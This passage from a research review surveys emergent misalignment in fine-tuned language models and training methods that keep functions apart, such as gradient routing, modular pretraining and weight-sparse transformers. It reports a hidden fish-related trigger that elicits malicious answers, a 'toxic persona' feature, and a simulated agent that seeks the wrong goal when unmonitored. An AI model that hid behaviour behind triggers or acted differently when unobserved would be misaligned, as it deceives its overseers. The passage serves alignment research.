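| Inoculation prompting | 9.75% | 52.47% | 1.92% | 53.17% |
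| Selected harmless examples | 1.48% | 52.35% | 0.30% | 52.80% |

The KL penalty weakened both rules. Unlike Soligo and colleagues' penalty, it applied to the training questions, so it also discouraged the narrow behavior. It prevented the model from learning arithmetic with the operators' meanings swapped. The penalized model got at most 1% of answers right, compared with 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning.

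Steering with the evil vector almost eliminated the broad rule and left the code rule intact, but it considerably weakened the medical rule. This may mean that bad medical advice depends more on malice than insecure code does, although each number comes from a single run. Inoculation preserved both narrow rules but only halved the broad misalignment. It was more effective in a larger, 32-billion-parameter model.

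The last method gave the clearest separation. The researchers added harmless examples equal to 5% of the training data, choosing ones to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did. They left out refusals, which would otherwise have dominated the selection. The misaligned models had been trained on data from other subjects, so the method didn't require examples of the particular bad behavior in advance.

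However, Dubiński and colleagues later found that fine-tuning on a mixture of insecure code and harmless chat could hide malicious behavior until the model received a code-like instruction. The same thing happened when the good and bad examples were much more alike. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no malicious answers to the standard questions, but when the question was about being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were malicious.

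This rule extends beyond recipes to other kinds of harm, but only when the prompt mentions fish or the sea. The harmless examples may therefore not have removed the broad rule in every context, even though the table shows low rates on unrelated questions.

Training on good examples after the bad ones raises the same concern. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers on their test to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Afterward, the model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so health advice had suppressed the broad misalignment while leaving more of the narrow behavior.

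Some of this apparent ease may depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to realign models almost immediately, but differences in answer length largely explained this. After the researchers equalized the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. These results don't explain away the GPT-4o experiment, but they show that quick recovery is weak evidence that training has removed a rule.

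All of these successful interventions weaken the broad rule and preserve the narrow one. A double dissociation would also require the reverse, such as a model that is malicious in general but still writes secure code. Without that evidence, the results are consistent with the narrow behavior having its own mechanism and the broad behavior being an optional addition to it.

### One direction for many behaviors

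Emergent misalignment affects many behaviors at once, but this does not necessarily rule out separate modules, because the behaviors could share a cause. Wang and colleagues looked for one with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of features, few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they selected 1,000 that became more active after training on bad data and tested whether changing each one affected the model's answers.

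The most powerful feature, called "toxic persona," is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious responses, and weakening it suppressed such responses in the fine-tuned models. The feature was also more active in every misaligned model examined than in any aligned one.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Features of this kind could also bring a misaligned model's rate of misaligned answers back nearly to its original level.

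But a shared direction need not be a shared mechanism. It may be a common control over mechanisms that are otherwise separate. Suppose that the tendency toward behavior i is

aᵢz + bᵢ,

where z is the strength of the shared direction, aᵢ is how strongly the behavior responds to it, and bᵢ is the contribution of everything else. Let a be 2 for lying and 1 for giving illegal advice. Raising z by 1 then raises the tendency to lie by 2 and the tendency to give illegal advice by 1. Someone who could change only z would conclude that the behaviors can't be tuned separately. Yet the model could have one mechanism for lying and another for illegal advice, and reducing the response of the first from 2 to 1 would leave the second unchanged.

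These mechanisms still wouldn't be parallel modules in the strict sense, because both would rely on the same computation of z. The design resembles a network with shared early layers and separate final weights.

Some evidence favors separate mechanisms over a single one. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions but didn't make it give more false answers. Strengthening a feature related to sarcasm and satire could increase false answers. Models fine-tuned on different data also misbehaved differently. Those trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful recommendations. However, several overlapping directions could also produce these results without separate mechanisms. To tell the difference, one would have to hold the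 shared directions fixed, disable the suspected mechanism for one behavior, and check whether the other behaviors persist.

### Does the direction transfer?

The common control may differ between datasets. Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that models misaligned by different datasets had very similar directions for misalignment, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this similarity depends on the format of the data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, a 2025 model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04.

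The version trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code version raised it to 15.28%. This is only one model, but the result suggests that the same supposed trait can have different directions in two fine-tuned copies of a model, and that ablating a direction that reduces the trait in one copy can increase it in another.

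Li and colleagues prefer to explain emergent misalignment by how similar a prompt is to the training data. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the original model's internal activity. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Changing the format of the data but not its content, such as by rewriting medical advice as a computer program, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

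The correlation looks stronger than it is because Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best result. Still, the original models showed almost no such correlation, so fine-tuning must have produced it.

They also argue that the pattern rules out a general evil persona, since models that were merely told to be evil didn't show it on average. The evidence for this is mixed, because Olmo had nearly the same correlation when told to be evil (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). A persona could also be more active on prompts that resemble the training data, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

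### Newer models

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison so far in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. They expressed each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 50% to 70% counts as 0.4.

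A model's misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions predicted how much its behavior changed overall well, but predicted which behaviors changed poorly. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behavior. The rate left about 40% of the variation in the behaviors unexplained. We would expect this if a common control affected behaviors that also had causes of their own. However, the researchers trained each combination only once, so some of the differences could come from chance in training.

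The models also differed in how far the effects of training spread. The average change was 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B, whose general abilities also declined, and 0.306 in Llama-3.3-70B. It was 0.079 in Gemma-4-31B, a 2026 model. Most of that change came from deception, which rose by 0.425, while hallucination and sycophancy hardly changed. In Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two newest models in the comparison, the average change was 0.001.

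Domingues and colleagues suggest that this last result may have occurred because the training had less effect on Qwen3.8 than on the other models. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which could change the attention weights in only 16 of Qwen3.8's 64 layers because the other 48 use a different mechanism to carry information between words. The result might also mean that some newer models learn narrow rules by default. To tell whether Qwen3.8 learned only the narrow rule or learned very little, one would also have to measure how often it gives bad answers on the subject it was trained on.

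## Training networks to keep functions apart

Researchers can decide before training which weights each function may use, instead of searching a finished network for separate functions. If the resulting network works as well as an ordinary one, separation is at least possible. Any loss in performance may indicate how much networks gain by sharing weights between functions. Liu and colleagues made an early attempt by penalizing long connections in very small networks, and newer methods work on language models.

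### Sending updates to chosen weights

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, controlled which parts of a network learn from each training example. Training normally works backward from the loss L. If a part v feeds its output to several parts u, the derivative for v is a sum over those parts. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a number α that the researcher chooses for that example:

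∂L/∂v = Σ α(v,u) × (∂L/∂u) × (∂u/∂v).

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0, no update passes from u back to v or to the weights that produce v. These numbers, called masks, affect only learning, so the whole network still contributes to every answer.

In one test, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redrew the images. Cloud and colleagues used digits 0 to 4 to train only the weights that produce the first 16 numbers, and digits 5 to 9 to train only the weights that produce the last 16. They also penalized large values. A new decoder trained on the last 16 numbers alone could redraw 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Ordinary training probably wouldn't separate the digits this way, because a network trained on only one of the two groups also encodes the other well.

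Functions separated less cleanly in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA". In the first eight layers, they restricted training on these tokens to 80 neurons per layer. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts, but by 1.94 on general web text. The neurons were also trained and used on other text, so the rest of the model had come to rely on them.

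A short round of training on general text repaired most of this damage. The researchers then tried to restore the lost knowledge by retraining the model on two virology texts. The loss remained 0.18 above its original level on virology, but only 0.03 above on general text. This is evidence of some separation, but only after the model had adapted to the deletion.

The effect also extended beyond the 20 chosen tokens. When Cloud and colleagues excluded those tokens from the measurement, the virology loss was still 0.17 above its original level. They call this *absorption*. Once a few labeled examples have created useful detectors in one region, the model also uses those detectors on related, unlabeled text, so it has less to learn elsewhere. Coupling through the shared loss can cause this.

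### Teaching the rest to work alone

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, addressed the reliance on the deleted neurons. (Panickssery, who helped pose the three questions in 2023, is one of the paper's authors.) They reserve a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the knowledge they want to remove, and treat three kinds of text differently:

| Training text | Parts that compute the answer | Weights that learn |
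|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the unwanted subject | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labeled as another subject | All except the reserved parts | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

The second row trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved parts, which the researchers delete at the end.

To measure how well this method tolerates missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then deleted the weights reserved for Spanish. In one run with a 64-million-parameter model, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish had leaked into the other weights. Larger models leaked less, although the largest was tiny by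 current standards.

Shilov and colleagues ran a more realistic test, targeting biology in a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. They compared this model with models trained without the biology articles. At any given loss on other subjects, their model was worse at biology, as intended. This was true even when the comparison model's training data also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which contain some biology.

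The drop in performance was equivalent to wasting about 5% or 6% of the training compute. The model also did worse on medicine, chemistry and environmental science than a model trained on everything except the biology articles. Biology probably helps predict text on those subjects, so some of this gap may be unavoidable.

Shilov and colleagues also checked how fast the knowledge returned, a test that would have been useful for the digit-and-pattern network. They retrained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model:

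| How the researchers removed biology | Biology tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (a method called RMU) | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology and related articles | 92 million |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 92 million |

The biology knowledge therefore returned about as slowly as in models that had never seen the biology articles. A slightly weaker model may relearn more slowly in general, so Shilov and colleagues also compared their model with filtered models that they had stopped early to match its general loss. Their model still relearned about as slowly as the filtered model trained without biology articles, at least in the later stages.

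### Switching subjects on and off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), training models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They added four small modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A large shared core was always active. Virology text always trained the virology modules but only sometimes trained the core. During training on general text, they sometimes switched on a random module so that the core would learn to work with or without it.

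At every model size, switching off a subject's modules had about the same effect as training a separate model without texts on that subject. The gap between retained and removed subjects grew with size, though the researchers trained the two largest models only once each.

Roland and colleagues report their results as a *compute ratio*. A ratio of 0.6 means the model's loss equals the loss an ordinary model reaches after 60% of its training. In 400-million-parameter models with labels on only half of the training data, removing the modules for the special subjects reduced the ratio on those subjects to 0.60. Filtering the labeled texts out of the training data reduced it only to 0.85, because the model still learned from the unlabeled ones. The ratio on general text was 0.96 with the modules and 0.99 with filtering.

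Gradually raising the strength of one subject's modules from zero to full restored performance on that subject to its normal level and left general performance unchanged. The network also did as well on virology with all four subjects' modules on as with only the virology modules on, although it had never run with all four on during training. When Roland and colleagues instead switched on all of the small additions trained separately with LoRA, virology performance fell.

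These modules can be tuned independently, but they aren't parallel modules. In each layer, a module takes as input what the core has computed so far and adds its output to the same running total, which later layers use. The core also retains much of the ability to predict text on each subject. In a test on children's stories, the compute ratio for a topic was 0.95 with its modules and 0.77 without them. An ordinary model trained without the topic reached 0.78, so most of the ability to predict those stories comes from general knowledge of language.

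### Separating rules instead of subjects

A label can determine which weights learn from virology and which from general text because the two are different inputs, but labeling the mixed images wouldn't separate the digit rule from the pattern rule, since both apply to every image. Cloud and colleagues tested a case closer to this problem, using a simulated agent that moves around a small grid with two goals, a diamond and a ghost. The agent should go to the diamond, but in most episodes the training signal doesn't indicate which goal it reached, and the agent can see whether a goal is being monitored.

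With an ordinary reward, the agent learned to avoid the ghost when monitored and to go to a nearby ghost when unmonitored. This resembles the difference that worried Vaintrob and Panickssery, between doing what is good and doing what looks good to overseers.

The researchers then gave the agent two modules and a small network that controlled how much each contributed. In monitored episodes, reaching the diamond trained one module and reaching the ghost trained the other. In all other episodes, the whole network learned normally. After training, the researchers used only the diamond module, and the agent went to the diamond even when no one was monitoring. When 5% of episodes were monitored, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much monitoring.

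Absorption again seems to have sorted the unlabeled experience. This is a good demonstration that a few labels can separate two behaviors that receive the same reward, but the setting is very simple, and each module had to produce sensible behavior by itself. In a language model, a bad rule might share so much with a good one that neither would work alone.

### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, imposed separation without specifying what should be separate. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which discourages the network from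 spreading a concept over many neurons.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few parts of the network as possible and replaced the rest with their average values. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Each circuit alone preserved performance on its task, and deleting it from the whole network severely damaged that performance.

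The circuit for closing strings needs two neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects a quotation mark, the other registers whether it is single or double, and the head carries this information to the end of the string. The circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between these parts and the rest of the network, so the parts could also serve other tasks. A small circuit therefore isn't necessarily a separate module. Gao and colleagues found that in more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

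The researchers also built one true parallel module into the models by hand, a table of bigram predictions that uses only the current token and adds its scores directly to the logits. The table improved the loss because the sparse weights no longer had to memorize common token pairs. In the ordinary models that Chang and Bergen studied, by contrast, removing the bigram subnetwork ruined the other predictions too. A simple rule can therefore have its own module, even though ordinary training seems to entangle it with the rest of the network.

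At a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same gives both smaller circuits and better predictions. But the researchers estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had trouble keeping the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

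### What the cost of separation means

The methods differ greatly in what they separate and what they need:

| Method | Separation achieved | Performance lost | Labels needed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues, virology model | Partial, and visible only after repair | General loss up 1.94 at deletion, 0.03 after repair and retraining | 20 chosen tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues, Wikipedia model | Biology returns as slowly as if never learned | About 5% or 6% of training compute | Subject labels for biology and some other articles |
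| Roland and colleagues, half-labeled model | Removed subjects fall to a ratio of 0.60 | About 4% of training compute on general text | Subject labels for half of the data |
| Gao and colleagues | Circuits 16 times smaller, but not fully separate | 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for equal ability | None |

These drawbacks suggest that ordinary networks may share parts because sharing helps. The best direct evidence comes from the story models, where Roland and colleagues varied how often training on the special topics could update the core. When it never did, the compute ratio was 0.90 on general stories and 0.88 on the retained topics. When it always did, the ratios rose to 0.97 and 1.04. But the ratio for topics whose modules were off also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89, so better performance came with less separation. This fits the theory that shared weights improve faster because they are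 trained on more of the data. The advantage of sharing might shrink if each module had enough data of its own.

Other apparent drawbacks of separation came almost entirely from the training procedure. At first, each training step in Roland and colleagues' modular models used only one kind of text. A 200-million-parameter modular model trained this way had a ratio of 0.75 on the retained special subjects, but an ordinary model trained the same way reached only 0.76. When the researchers mixed different kinds of text within each step and kept every module's updates separate, the modular model's ratio rose to 1.11, and removal worked as well as before. They ran this comparison only once.

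The inefficiency of sparse networks is also hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues attribute part of it to neurons that stop working during training and to hardware that handles scattered weights poorly. Neither problem is evidence that functions benefit from sharing parts of a network. Their constraint also limits connections within each function as well as between functions, so it could reduce performance even if the functions were already separate.

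Ordinary networks may also be entangled because nothing in training discourages it. When Roland and colleagues always kept a random module on during general training, the core's ratio fell to 0.79 once they switched all the modules off. When modules were on only about half the time, the ratio was 0.93. The core relied on the modules in the first case because it was never trained without them. In an ordinary network without dropout, every part is always present, so the same reliance can develop whether or not it improves the final result.

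We should be equally careful about inferring that separation occurs naturally. Roland and colleagues cite Golechha and colleagues (2025), who found that a penalty favoring separate clusters made circuits smaller but didn't make the clusters more specialized. The 16-fold difference in circuit size doesn't prove that ordinary networks mix their functions 16 times as much, because Gao and colleagues counted circuits neuron by neuron, which can make functions look mixed even when they have separate directions.

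One of their results does suggest that sparse and ordinary networks can use similar mechanisms. A sparse model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The prediction was correct, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.
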